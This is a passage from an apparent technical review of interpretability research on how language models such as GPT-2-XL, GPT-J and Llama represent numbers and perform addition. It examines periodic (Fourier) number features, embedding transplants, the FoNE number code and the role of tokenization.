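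These results show where the model combines the operands into a sum, but not how. Kantamneni and Tegmark write that they do not know exactly how the model turns the helices for a and b into the helix for a + b. They suspect that the MLPs use the trigonometric identities above, but they could not isolate the multiplication those identities require. Small networks can also learn a variant called the Pizza algorithm, which combines the angles differently, so finding helices for both the operands and the sum does not establish which method the model uses to add.

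The view that fine-tuning sharpens an existing calculation could still be correct despite this gap. It requires the pretrained model to turn periodic features of the operands into periodic features of the sum, but the steps could be many separate rules of thumb.

### Twenty-eight neurons in Llama

The helix of the sum fitted Llama-3.1-8B less well than the other two models, and Kantamneni and Tegmark thought Llama likely uses a modified method. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) later examined Llama more closely in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. They found a small part of the residual stream around layer 18 that determines which sum the model gives, then searched that layer's MLP for neurons that write to that part.

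Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in that MLP. Each fires periodically as the sum increases, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and writes to the circle of the same period. Setting the 28 neurons to zero lowered Llama's accuracy on sums of numbers up to 100 from 95% to 24%. Setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero instead lowered it only to 86%. Most of the additional errors came from sums of two large numbers, which led the researchers to suspect they had missed some neurons with long periods.

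Together, these neurons can also produce an exact angle, though each one is crude. Each neuron adds an arrow in a fixed direction on its circle, and the arrow is longer when the neuron is more active. For a question that amounts to 18 + 4, the arrows of the period-5 neurons add up to an arrow at the angle for 22, which is also the angle for 2, 7 and 12. The other groups do the same on their own circles.

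Two of the 28 neurons deal with parity. When Feucht and colleagues switched off only those two on questions about months, the model moved probability from the right answer to neighbouring months of the wrong parity. High-frequency waves have the same role in the fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, but Llama did not need fine-tuning on addition to develop this mechanism.

Llama's MLPs are a plausible place for the missing multiplication, because each neuron multiplies two numbers that it computes separately from the residual stream. In questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons compute one number mainly from the first operand and the other mainly from the second, which gives the kind of product the identities require. But in plain sums, both numbers depend on both operands in all 28 neurons, so this study does not isolate the trigonometric multiplication for ordinary addition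 either.

When asked which month comes six months after August, Llama first computes 6 + 8 = 14, using neurons that it also uses for ordinary sums, and then converts 14 to February. Pretraining on text evidently gave this model a general-purpose way to add small numbers. If GPT-2-XL had a similar method, even an inaccurate one, fine-tuning on addition could start from it.

### Errors that are multiples of ten

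The mistakes of pretrained models also support this view. Without changing any weights, Zhou and colleagues gave their test sums, with operands up to 260, to GPT-J and to Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters. Neither model could do the task from the question alone, so each prompt included four solved examples.

Of GPT-J's wrong answers, 93% were off by a multiple of 10, as were 73% of Phi-2's. If wrong answers were random, only about a tenth would be off by a multiple of 10. When the models were wrong, they mostly got the last digit right and the size wrong, as the fine-tuned GPT-2-XL did when Zhou and colleagues removed the low frequencies from its MLP layers. In both prompted models, the outputs of the last 15 attention and MLP layers also had spikes at periods near 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, as in the fine-tuned model.

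These spectra show that the prompted models contain periodic components, but Zhou and colleagues did not filter them out to test whether the models' answers would get worse. Kantamneni and Tegmark's patching experiments provide some of the missing evidence for GPT-J. Phi-2 has no such evidence, and its errors fit the pattern less closely.

GPT-J achieved 80.5% from an instruction alone in Kantamneni and Tegmark's test, which used the form "a+b=" with numbers below 100. Zhou and colleagues used larger numbers and phrases such as "Put together 15 and 93". GPT-J may have needed examples there to recognise the questions as addition, to cope with the larger range, or both.

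Solved examples in a prompt do not change a model's weights, so the parts of the network that do the adding must already exist. But the model uses them only when the prompt is right. Fine-tuning may work partly by making the model start the calculation whenever a prompt uses one of the five phrasings, which would raise accuracy a great deal without improving the arithmetic.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also examined GPT-J's errors in adding numbers below 100. The model got 19.5% of the sums wrong, and more than half of its wrong responses were numbers. Of those numbers, 45.7% were exactly ten too low and 27.9% were exactly ten too high.

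Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant tendency for answers that are ten too low to occur when the last digits of the operands add up to 10 or more. They therefore rejected the obvious explanation, a forgotten carry, which would produce such errors mainly in those cases. Their test cannot rule out that carrying causes a few of the errors.

They suspect the readout instead. Over the possible answers from 0 to 198, the strongest wave in GPT-J's final logits most often has a period of 10, so the numbers ten above and ten below the right answer also get high scores. The logits also usually slope downwards, which favours the number ten below. If they are right, GPT-J often computes the correct sum internally but loses it in the last step. Fine-tuning could then correct many of these errors by strengthening the long-period waves in the output, while leaving the rest of the calculation almost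 unchanged.

Researchers can study closed models only through their behaviour. Zhou and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 without examples in the prompt. All the errors of the two OpenAI models were multiples of 10, as were 87% of PaLM-2's. They offered periodic features as a hypothesis for these models, and the evidence supports no more than that. Forgetting a carry in column addition also produces an answer that is off by 10 or 100, so a model could make such errors without periodic features. The three models had also been trained further to follow instructions, which makes them poor evidence for what pretraining alone produces.

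### From pretrained models to fine-tuned ones

The case for sharpening is that the pretrained and fine-tuned models calculate in similar ways. Pretrained GPT-J and Llama and fine-tuned GPT-2-XL all combine waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 with slower components that indicate size. The order of the steps is also similar. GPT-J builds the sum in layers 14–18 of 28, which would correspond to layers 24–31 of a 48-layer network. In the fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, the approximate answer becomes readable between layers 20 and 30. Because the fine-tuning used small updates, it is simpler to suppose that they adjusted an existing calculation than that they replaced it with a similar one.

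Low accuracy before fine-tuning would not refute this view. In the small network studied by Nanda and colleagues, the Fourier calculation grew between about epoch 1,400 and epoch 9,400, while the network still failed on new sums. Accuracy rose only when training had also begun to remove the memorised answers that interfered with the calculation. So a network can contain most of a working method long before its accuracy improves, though this network learned a different task and had no pretraining.

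*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) provides a precedent from another task, tracking which object is in which box. Versions of Llama-7B fine-tuned on arithmetic did this with 82% accuracy, compared with 66% for the original model. The attention heads that carry out the task in the original model still accounted for 88–89% of the fine-tuned models' performance, but the fine-tuned models also used additional heads. The study did not examine how the models add.

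The inference is weakest for GPT-2-XL itself. GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B have between 6 and 8 billion parameters, and even Phi-2 is almost twice the size of GPT-2-XL. The larger models may have learned to add from text while GPT-2-XL learned only to represent numbers. Fine-tuning could then have built a similar calculation on those number features because it is a good way to use them, so the similarity would not show that GPT-2-XL had the calculation before fine-tuning.

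The resemblance is also incomplete. In GPT-J, the MLPs build the sum and write most of the output to the logits, while in the fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, attention layers supply much of the information about the last digit. The five GPT-J heads that pass the sum helix to the logits may be counterparts to those attention layers, but they contribute less. This difference may come only from the architectures, or it may mean that the two models calculate differently.

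A more direct test is to compare one model before and after fine-tuning. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama on month questions. The existing base-10 circles became cleaner after fine-tuning, but copying the cleaner operand circles into the original model hardly improved its answers.

If the sharpening view is right about GPT-2-XL, such a comparison should show that the pretrained model gets some sums right when the prompt includes a few solved examples, and that its wrong answers tend to be off by multiples of 10. The MLP in layer 33 should already favour numbers with the same parity as the sum, and attention in layer 40 should favour numbers with the same last digit, though both preferences should be weaker than after fine-tuning. Removing high frequencies from the attention layers should cause errors in the last digit both before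 and after fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning should then strengthen these contributions without moving the computation to other layers. If GPT-2-XL resembles GPT-J, the low-frequency Fourier components should improve most, because the pretrained model would mainly fail to distinguish answers ten apart. Parts of the two models should also be interchangeable. For example, inserting the fine-tuned model's helix for the sum into the pretrained model should improve its answers, since the pretrained model's later layers would already be able to use it.

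The best test of this view is to examine the last token of the prompt before fine-tuning. The number embeddings contain the residues of 15 and 93 whether or not the model can add, so finding them at the last token would be weak evidence for the view. For the view to be correct, the residues of the sum, 108, must also be present there in a form that affects the answer. If they appear only after fine-tuning, GPT-2-XL did not already have this calculation to sharpen.

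## The view that fine-tuning builds a new calculation on inherited number features

If the residues of the sum appear at the last token only after fine-tuning, then pretraining gave GPT-2-XL a way to represent numbers, and training on sums taught it to add them. This is plausible because ordinary text contains far more numbers than worked sums. Dates, prices and lists can shape the vectors for numbers even if pretraining rarely rewards correct addition. *FoNE* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the group that fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, tracked the number embeddings of Pythia models through pretraining and found that the periodic features emerged gradually, at the same frequencies in models of different sizes.

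The best evidence for this view comes from networks that learned to add after researchers gave them a number code and nothing else.

### Addition learned from pretrained embeddings

Zhou and colleagues trained the 12-layer GPT-2-small on the same sums as GPT-2-XL. When it started from random weights, it answered 53.95% of the test sums correctly after training converged. They then copied in the pretrained token embeddings, kept them fixed during training, and gave every other layer random weights. This network reached 100% and converged much faster. The result held across five random seeds, and the networks without pretrained embeddings stayed below 60%.

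A token's embedding is the same in every prompt, so it can encode that 15 ends in 5 but not that 15 and 93 add up to 108. The attention and MLP layers were randomly initialised and contained no arithmetic either, so the network must have learned to add during training. It scored higher than the fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, which has twelve times as many parameters.

The argument is stronger because the embeddings came from GPT-2-small, which Zhou and colleagues note often struggles with mathematical tasks. Pretraining had given this model number embeddings good enough for perfect addition without making it good at arithmetic, which suggests that a useful representation of numbers can form before any reliable method of adding.

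The transplant experiment shows that a transformer can learn a new calculation from inherited embeddings, but not that ordinary fine-tuning works this way. The fine-tuned GPT-2-XL also inherited its attention and MLP layers, which may already have been able to add a little. The transplant model had random layers instead, so it could not have inherited any ability to add from them.

The transplanted network also had much more training, with 700 epochs and an initial learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 50 epochs and 1 × 10⁻⁵ for the fine-tuned GPT-2-XL. The learning rate summed over all updates, a rough measure of how far training can move the weights, was 70 times as large. The network converged before the end and may not have needed all of this training, but its success does not show that 50 epochs of small updates are enough to build a calculation.

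It is also unclear how the transplanted network adds. Zhou and colleagues report no layer spectra or frequency-filtering results for it, so its use of periodic features is inferred from its accuracy.

Zhou and colleagues do not report the reverse transplant, which would keep GPT-2-XL's pretrained layers, replace its number embeddings with random vectors and then train the whole network on addition. If spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 returned to the embeddings, the pretrained layers would probably contain mechanisms that work best with periodic inputs. If the network did no better than one trained from scratch, pretraining would be more likely to have helped mainly through the embeddings.

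### Which part of the embeddings helps

GPT-2 ties its input and output embeddings, so freezing one normally freezes the other. The transplant may therefore have given the network a way to represent answers as well as operands. To answer 108, the last layer has to produce a vector that matches the vector for 108 better than those for 107, 109, 98 and 118. The pretrained vectors already differ in periodic ways that make this easier.

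A network that starts from random weights has to learn the output code from the sums, and some answers appear in fewer sums than others. No operand exceeds 260, so the numbers from 261 to 520 occur only as answers. Only one pair of operands adds up to 519, and only one to 520. In the pretrained table, the vectors for these numbers use the same code as the vectors for the operands.

Zhou and colleagues write that they used published GPT-2 checkpoints and default hyperparameters, but they do not say whether the two matrices stayed tied, and they released no code that would show this. Someone could separate the two effects by untying the matrices and using the pretrained vectors only at the input or only at the output. If most of the effect came from the output vectors, the result would be stronger evidence about how the network selects an answer than about how it combines the operands.

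Pretrained embeddings also encode the size of numbers, in addition to periodic features. When Zhou and colleagues sorted GPT-2's number embeddings into ten clusters, the clusters reflected the size of the numbers and whether they were multiples of 10. A network that starts with similar vectors for 92 and 93 can use what it learns about 15 + 92 to answer 15 + 93. With random vectors, it first has to learn that the two numbers are neighbours. Pretrained vectors may also differ in length from newly initialised ones, which would affect the size of the network's first scores and updates.

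Freezing the embeddings could also matter, because the network trained from scratch could adjust its embeddings to fit individual training sums, whereas the transplanted network could not. Zhou and colleagues report no control with frozen random embeddings. The comparison network is also weak. GPT-2-XL reached 94.44% from random weights with twice the initial learning rate, so part of GPT-2-small's low score may come from its size or training settings.

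The most useful control would remove only the periodic part of the pretrained embeddings. An experimenter could take the Fourier transform of the 521 number vectors, set components 52, 104, 156, 208 and 260 to zero, and transform back. Those components have periods of 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2, so they hold everything that depends only on the last digit. The vectors would keep their information about the numbers' size, and rescaling could restore their original lengths. A probe should confirm that the residues are gone, because Fu and colleagues found that the spectrum alone does not reliably show what a classifier can decode.

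If accuracy with these altered embeddings fell back towards 54%, the periodic part would be essential, but if it stayed near 100%, information about size would be enough. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the network learns to use the Fourier features, but they did not run this test. They did establish that something in the pretrained embeddings makes addition much easier to learn.

### From sums to products

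Multiplication offers another way to separate a number code from a calculation. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of its factors, so residues are as useful here as in addition. But adding the factors' angles gives the last digit of their sum, not their product. On the circle of period 10, 7 is at 252° and 8 is at 288°. These add up to 540°, which is equivalent to 180°, the angle for 5. This is the last digit of 7 + 8 = 15, but 7 × 8 = 56 ends in 6. A network that multiplies with residues can keep the same number code but needs a different calculation.

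Zhou and colleagues expected the number code to be useful beyond addition and tested this by fine-tuning GPT-2-XL on multiplication. They included products up to 10,000, used five phrasings and trained for 25 epochs with an initial learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁴, ten times the rate for addition. The model reached 74.58% validation accuracy. The logits from its last 15 attention and MLP layers had spikes at periods near 2, 2.5, 3.3, 5 and 10.

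The spike near 3.3 is the only one that did not appear after fine-tuning on addition. A wave of period 10/3 completes three cycles in every ten numbers, so it encodes the same property as the other four waves, the last digit. Together, the five waves make up the full set for period 10. With suitable strengths, they can give one last digit a high score and all nine others the same low score. Without the wave of period 10/3, some wrong digits must score higher than others.

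A network can also make this wave from those it already has. If x is a number's angle on the circle of period 10, then

cos x cos 2x = ½ (cos x + cos 3x)

The left side multiplies a wave of period 10 by a wave of period 5, and the last term on the right has period 3.3. The extra spike could therefore come from a new combination of inherited features. If the wave was absent from the layers' outputs before fine-tuning, then fine-tuning changed what those layers compute. Zhou and colleagues do not report the pretrained model's spectrum on multiplication questions, so it is unclear whether the wave was new.

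The four other spikes are weaker evidence than they were for addition. GPT-2-XL's output matrix has spikes of its own, so even a vector unrelated to the question will tend to produce number scores with those periods. The filter experiments showed that the model needed the waves for addition, but Zhou and colleagues report no such experiments for multiplication. The wave of period 3.3 is harder to explain this way because it is not among the peaks they list for the pretrained embeddings, although fine-tuning may have changed the output matrix.

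Many of the products are also too large for a single GPT-2 token, and Zhou and colleagues do not explain how they handled answers that the tokenizer splits. If the first token of 6,208 were 62, for instance, that token would end in 2, although the product ends in 8. The residues in the first token's scores would then have no simple connection to the factors' last digits.

The multiplication run is therefore compatible with the idea that the model uses a shared number code and learns a calculation for the task, but it does not test that idea closely. Its lower accuracy suggests that a good code for numbers does not make every operation easy to learn.

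### Fourier features written in by hand

Fourier Number Embedding (FoNE) removes pretraining from the comparison. Zhou and colleagues calculate periodic features with a formula and give them to a network with random weights, so the network doesn't have to learn them. Each number takes up one token, however long it is, and each digit takes up two dimensions of the token's vector.

For a two-digit number, the formula uses circles of period 10 and 100. The number 18 is at 288° on the first and at 64.8° on the second, so its code is

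[cos 288°, sin 288°, cos 64.8°, sin 64.8°] = [0.309, −0.951, 0.426, 0.905]

A third digit would add a circle of period 1,000, and decimal places add circles of period 1, 0.1 and so on. The circle of period 100 in principle determines both digits of 18, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it, compared with 36° on the circle of period 10, so a network that had only the circle of period 100 could easily confuse 18 with 19. Zeros fill the remaining dimensions, and the network adds the resulting vector to a learned vector that marks the token as a number.

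In the output, similarly, the first two entries of the final vector represent the last digit of the answer, the next two the tens digit, and so on. The decoder compares each pair with ten points on a circle, one for each digit from 0 to 9, and selects the best match. For 18 + 64 = 82, the first pair should point to 2, at 72°, and the second to 8, at 288°.

The code makes addition easier, but adding the angles doesn't always give the right answer. For 18 + 64, the angles add to 72° on the first circle and 295.2° on the second, and the nearest digits are 2 and 8, the correct digits of 82. For 18 + 71, the second angle is 320.4°. The nearest digit is 9, at 324°, so adding the angles would give 99 instead of 89. The network has to learn to use the last digit to correct the tens digit.

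Zhou and colleagues compared FoNE with three other ways of feeding numbers to networks that start from random weights. One uses a token for each digit, and another uses the Llama 3.2 tokenizer, which splits numbers into chunks. The third, xVal, multiplies a single learned vector by the value of the number. They searched for the best learning rate for each method. In their comparison of training costs, the networks reached these accuracies:

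| Number code | Decimal addition | Subtraction | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoNE | 100% | 100% | 98.56% |
| One token per digit | 99.85% | 99.71% | 81.21% |
| Llama 3.2 tokenizer | 97.94% | 91.66% | 8.05% |
| xVal | 0.44% | 3.41% | 0% |

With enough data, a network that reads separate digits also adds almost perfectly, so FoNE's main advantage for addition is that it needs fewer examples. On sums of six-digit numbers with three digits after the decimal point, a FoNE network with about 38 million parameters reached 99% accuracy after training on 6,400 examples. The networks with digit tokens or Llama's tokenizer needed 409,600, or 64 times as many. Zhou and colleagues mention only training sizes that are 3,200 times a power of two. If they tested no sizes in between, the true ratio could be from about 32 to 128.

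The FoNE network also beat a pretrained Llama-3.2-1B fine-tuned on the same data, and on decimal addition it needed 3,200 training examples to do so. The Llama model has about 33 times as many parameters, and similar models also have periodic number features. But its tokenizer splits these long numbers, so it has to combine several tokens to represent each operand and generate several more for the answer. FoNE represents each number as one token and predicts all the digits of the answer at once. The result shows the value of combining this input and output method with a handwritten number code. It does not imply that a code learned in pretraining is worse than a handwritten one when both use one token per number.

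xVal comes closer to the control missing from the embedding transplant. It also uses one token per number, but it represents only size, with no periods. Its answers were often approximately right but almost never exact. This suggests that size alone is a poor basis for exact addition. The comparison is not clean, however, because xVal predicts a continuous value that Zhou and colleagues then round, whereas FoNE chooses separate digits.

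They also tried a plain digit code, in which 567 becomes 5, 6 and 7. The best network with this code reached 99.3% on decimal addition after 100 epochs, while FoNE did better after 6 epochs. So a network that receives the digits in one token can reach most of the accuracy without any circles. The circles seem to make learning faster and more precise, although this comparison also changed the training objective from classifying digits to minimising numerical error.

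When FoNE's circles were based on period 5 instead of 10, accuracy fell to 1.55% on integer addition and 1.52% on decimal addition. Zhou and colleagues explain that this code cannot distinguish 2 from 7, and the digits in the wrong answers they list are typically off by 5. A network that found all six digits of an answer correctly mod 5 but had to guess between two candidates for each would get 1 answer in 64 right, or 1.56%. The near match suggests that the network had learned most of the calculation and scored low because its output code could not express the result.

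The match between period and number base also matters, though the results are less consistent. When Zhou and colleagues wrote the numbers in base 5, a code of period 5 reached 100% accuracy in 6 epochs. They write that periods 7 and 8 gave low accuracy, but their table lists 16.38% for period 7 and 99.97% for period 8. Some baselines are also erratic. On addition modulo a fixed number, ordinary tokenization reached 99.99% for modulus 113 but 0.89% for modulus 97. The arithmetic doesn't obviously explain this difference, so individual runs may depend heavily on training conditions.

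FoNE's advantage also depends on the operation, because a good number code makes some calculations easy to learn and leaves others difficult. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), which proposes a rival code, describes addition in FoNE as a simple, local operation but multiplication as a complex one.

The FoNE results make it more plausible that GPT-2-XL could learn addition quickly from inherited features during fine-tuning. Periodic features helped networks that had never seen text, so their benefit does not depend on a calculation learned in pretraining. But FoNE supplies exact features at both the input and the output, as the transplant may also have done with its frozen embeddings. Features learned from text are noisier, and Zhou and colleagues found that they could be improved. They added a simplified FoNE to the existing tokens of a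 pretrained Llama model with about a billion parameters, then trained it and an unmodified copy on 15 billion tokens of mathematical text. The modified model correctly answered 59.00% of four-digit additions and 35.75% of five-digit additions, compared with 51.35% and 29.40% for the unmodified copy.

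## The view that tokenization explains why models trained from scratch lack the features

Some networks trained only on sums develop periodic number features, so pretraining on text is not the only source of these features. Whether they form seems to depend on how the tokenizer splits the numbers. On this view, GPT-2-XL trained from scratch lacked the features because adding single-token numbers did not require them.

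The main evidence comes from a 2026 paper by Fu and four colleagues, a group that includes all four people who wrote the GPT-2-XL study. They trained smaller networks on sums with one-token and several-token numbers instead of retraining GPT-2-XL, so any conclusion about GPT-2-XL is an inference from their results.

### One token per number or several

Each network was a 12-layer Transformer with tied embeddings and about 300 million parameters. It started from random weights and trained on 3 billion tokens of examples in the form a+b=c, with the loss computed only on the answer tokens. Fu and colleagues used two optimizers (procedures for turning errors into weight changes), each with two random seeds. AdamW is a standard choice, and Muon is a newer one for the weight matrices of hidden layers. In the settings they list for Muon, AdamW still updates the embeddings at the same learning rate,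 so any difference in the embeddings between optimizers probably comes from the other layers.

The long sums had operands of one to nine digits, with up to three digits per token. The short sums covered every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 whose total is at most 999, so each operand and each answer was a single token. There are only about 500,000 of these pairs, and training went through them roughly 1,000 times.

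Models trained on the long sums with either optimizer reached near-perfect accuracy on both training and test sums. Their embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999 had sharp Fourier peaks, and linear probes recovered the residues mod 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. Fu and colleagues also trained a stricter probe, which maps the embeddings onto a single circle and reads the last digit from the angle. Compared with 10% for guessing, it was right for 84% of test numbers when the model had been trained on long sums and 11% when it had been trained on short ones.

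Training on short sums gave no consistent result. Under Muon, the embeddings had Fourier peaks, but not at periods 2, 5 or 10, and probes stayed near chance. Under AdamW, the network trained with one seed memorised the training sums, then began to answer new ones correctly after roughly 1.5 to 2 billion tokens, a delayed improvement known as grokking. With the other seed, the network never fitted all its training sums, and its test accuracy stayed at chance. The paper reports probes near chance for every modulus in this setting, while the project's web page says, slightly more cautiously, that Fourier features emerge "only sometimes".

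The AdamW network that generalized is the most informative of these, because it learned to add without separable residues in its embeddings. A failed run would be weak evidence, since a network that cannot add may have no useful representation of numbers. The probes tested only the embeddings, so a later layer of this network could still compute residues. In GPT-2-XL trained from scratch, though, Zhou and colleagues found no high-frequency spikes in the last 15 layers either.

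### Why split numbers wrap around

Consider 457,832 + 268,491 in three-digit tokens. The last tokens add up to 832 + 491 = 1,323, but the answer has room for only three digits there, so the network must output 323 and carry 1. The first tokens then give 457 + 268 + 1 = 726, and the whole answer is 726,323. In general, each token of the answer satisfies

cᵢ = (aᵢ + bᵢ + γᵢ) mod 1000

where i counts tokens from the right, starting at 0, and γᵢ is the incoming carry, which is 0 or 1. The last token has no incoming carry, so γ₀ = 0. The formula assumes that the tokenizer groups digits from the right, as commas do. If it split 1,234 into 123 and 4, the tokens of a long and a short number would not line up.

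Under this rule, 323 is the correct last token for both 200 + 123 and 832 + 491, although the totals are 323 and 1,323. A network that placed numbers along a line would have to give 323 the highest score at two distant points and a lower score everywhere between them. On a circle with 1,000 places, the two totals fall on the same point. Waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 also return to the same value after 1,000 numbers, but a wave with period 7 does not, since 323 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7 and 1,323 leaves none.

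Size still matters in these sums. A network that writes its answer from left to right has to output 726 before 323, so it must first compute that 832 + 491 reaches 1,000 and carries 1 into the 726. Training on long sums therefore rewards a representation that encodes both residues and size, as the helix does.

Fu and colleagues give tied embeddings an important role in this explanation. Every time the network learns to output 323, training changes the vector that also represents 323 as an operand, so the pressure to wrap around acts directly on the embeddings. *Beyond Neural Collapse (2026)*, a study of modular addition, offers some indirect support, noting that in earlier experiments the last layer usually became organized before the embeddings settled. With tied embeddings, the input vectors would become organized early too. GPT-2 also ties its embeddings by default, so tying alone cannot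 produce the features.

One step of the explanation is weaker than the rest. Fu and colleagues argue that the wrap-around pushes the embeddings towards high total power at period 1,000, and therefore towards some power at every period that divides 1,000. But for exactly 1,000 numbers, the total power at period 1,000 includes every wave except the constant. It is high whenever the number vectors differ, even if they lie on a straight line, so it does not explain why the power is concentrated at periods 2, 5 and 10.

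Wrapping around at 1,000 allows many other waves. For example, a wave that completes 143 cycles in 1,000 numbers, with a period just under 7, also returns to its starting value after 1,000. The network that Nanda and colleagues trained to add modulo 113 used non-integer periods like this one. The mod-1000 rule is therefore a good reason for a periodic code, but something more must determine which periods are used.

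### Why single-token sums allow other codes

No total in the short training set exceeds 999, so every sum, such as 124 + 251 = 375, has the same answer in ordinary arithmetic, modulo 1000 and modulo 1111. Each number is also a single token that doesn't show its digits, so the network can learn the sums without learning that 375 and 385 both end in 5.

A straight line is one code that works. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, showed why in a toy network that adds the vectors of its two operands and passes the result to a decoder. Suppose the network has learned that 6 + 8 = 14. If the vectors for 5 and 9 have the same sum as those for 6 and 8, the decoder gives 14 for 5 + 9 as well, without ever having seen that pair. When this holds for all pairs with equal totals, the number vectors must have the form

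E(k) = u + k v

which is a row of evenly spaced points on a line. In experiments with the numbers 0 to 9, such lines began to form once the training data contained about 40% of the pairs.

The same toy network arranges numbers in a circle when it learns modular addition. Modulo 10, 5 + 9 and 1 + 3 both give 4. If the numbers were on a line, the two vector sums would be ten steps apart, and the decoder would have to map both to 4 while mapping the sums between them to other answers. On a circle, the decoder can assign each answer a slice of the plane.

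If GPT-2-XL trained from scratch placed numbers along a line, that would also explain why its wrong answers were off by only 1 or 2, since neighbouring numbers are the easiest to confuse on a line. This is a guess, because Zhou and colleagues did not look for a line in its embeddings. A large Transformer can represent numbers in more ways than the toy network can, and the irregular peaks under Muon suggest that at least some of the networks trained on short sums learned an encoding other than a plain line.

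If models lack periodic features because the task has no wrap-around, a model with single-token numbers should learn them when the task is modular. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer Transformer from random weights to add modulo 59, with one token for each number from 0 to 58. Some operands were variables whose values appeared earlier in the prompt. The inputs to the MLP's neurons almost perfectly matched the sum of a cosine wave in one operand and a cosine wave in the other. When they isolated the part of the network that does the addition, it answered 99.94% of all pairs correctly. They analysed a single training run and measured the waves in the MLP rather than in the embeddings, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that single tokens by themselves prevent periodic features.

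Even a modular task does not guarantee circular embeddings. *The Clock and the Pizza (2023)* found that the embeddings of networks trained on addition modulo 59 usually formed circles, but sometimes formed lines or looping figures called Lissajous curves. Fu and colleagues found the same periods in all their long-sum runs, but with two seeds per optimizer they could easily have missed an occasional exception.

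### Changing the tokenizer and the number base

Apart from tokenization, the long sums differ from the short ones in having larger numbers and far more distinct examples, and either difference might have shaped the features. Fu and colleagues therefore trained networks on six-digit addition with two tokenizers. One split numbers into groups of three digits, and the other had a single token for most numbers up to six digits. Only the network with three-digit tokens developed the expected spectrum and separable residues modulo 2, 5 and 10.

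This control holds the arithmetic fixed, but a tokenizer with one token for each number up to 999,999 needs a thousand times as many number tokens, and the network trains on each of them much less often. At the width of 1,024 that Fu and colleagues list for their Transformers, a million number embeddings would contain about a billion parameters, several times as many as the rest of the model. The network may have failed to form residues partly because it trained on each number too few times. The short sums avoid this problem because they use only 1,000 number tokens and repeat them constantly. Both comparisons favour the tokenization view, and each makes up for the main weakness of the other.

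A cleaner test of the wrap-around would keep the 1,000 single tokens and change only the answers. One network would train on ordinary sums up to 999, and another on all pairs, with totals reduced modulo 1000. If the second network developed separable residues modulo 2, 5 and 10, splitting answers across several tokens would matter only because it makes sums wrap around.

Fu and colleagues tested where the periods come from by training models on six-digit sums written in three number bases. After training in base 10, probes had perfect accuracy for mod 2, 5 and 10, and after training in base 15 they had perfect accuracy for mod 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the Fourier peaks appeared at arbitrary frequencies and probe accuracy stayed at chance. When a network learns from sums alone, its periods therefore depend on the base in which the numbers are written, and Transformers have no built-in bias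 toward periods 2, 5 and 10.

Fu and colleagues explain the pattern with the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which generalizes the fact that a number's residues mod 2 and mod 5 determine its last digit. If a modulus is the product of two numbers that share no factor, addition with that modulus splits into two smaller, independent additions. Addition mod 10 splits into addition mod 2 and mod 5, and addition mod 15 splits into addition mod 3 and mod 5, but 16 is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 and cannot be split this way. They conclude that training in base 16 does too little to make a network learn the smaller residues.

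The theorem does not fully explain the base-16 result. In base 16, as in base 10, the parity of a sum depends only on the parity of its terms, so learning parity would halve the number of possible answers. Base 16 does lack an independent second residue to combine with parity. But three-digit tokens in base 10 pose a further problem for the explanation. They wrap at 1,000, which the theorem splits into 8 and 125, not into 2 and 5. Parity is then only one part of the residue mod 8, much as it is one part of the residue mod 16, yet the base-10 networks learned parity and the base-16 network did not.

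Periodic features in general also don't require a modulus with coprime factors, since Nanda and colleagues' network learned them for the prime 113. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) trained small MLPs and Transformers with many moduli, including primes, powers of 2 such as 64 and 256, and other composite numbers. The neurons learned waves in every case, and the number of different frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. The researchers concluded that the choice of modulus has little effect on what a network ultimately learns.

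On their account, a network can combine almost any set of frequencies. Each wave favours a group of numbers around the right answer, and only the right answer is near the peak of every wave. Suppose one cosine wave completes one cycle in 16 numbers, another completes three, and both peak at the right answer:

| Distance from the right answer | One cycle | Three cycles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
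| 1 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.38 | 0.92 | 0.54 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The right answer has the highest total, and no other distance has a total above 1.31. Neither wave separates even numbers from odd ones, because the two groups have the same average position on both circles. A network that used such waves could add correctly in base 16 even though a linear probe for parity performed at chance.

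The arbitrary peaks that Fu and colleagues found in base 16 are compatible with this method, so the network may have learned a periodic code that probes for small residues cannot detect. The network also may not have learned to add well, in which case its probes would be poor evidence about number bases. Why the base-10 and base-15 networks settled on periods that divide the base remains unexplained, since McCracken and colleagues found networks succeeding with many other frequencies. Bases 8 and 9 would be useful further tests because both are powers of a single prime. If the Chinese Remainder Theorem is the right explanation, networks should fail to form small residues in both.

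### Other networks trained on several-token arithmetic

Several other recent studies trained small networks from scratch with one token per digit. The wrap-around argument applies to these networks with 10 in place of 1,000, since each digit of a sum equals the digits in its column plus the carry, modulo 10. None of the studies tests the tokenization view directly, but they give some evidence on whether the argument holds beyond Fu and colleagues' networks.

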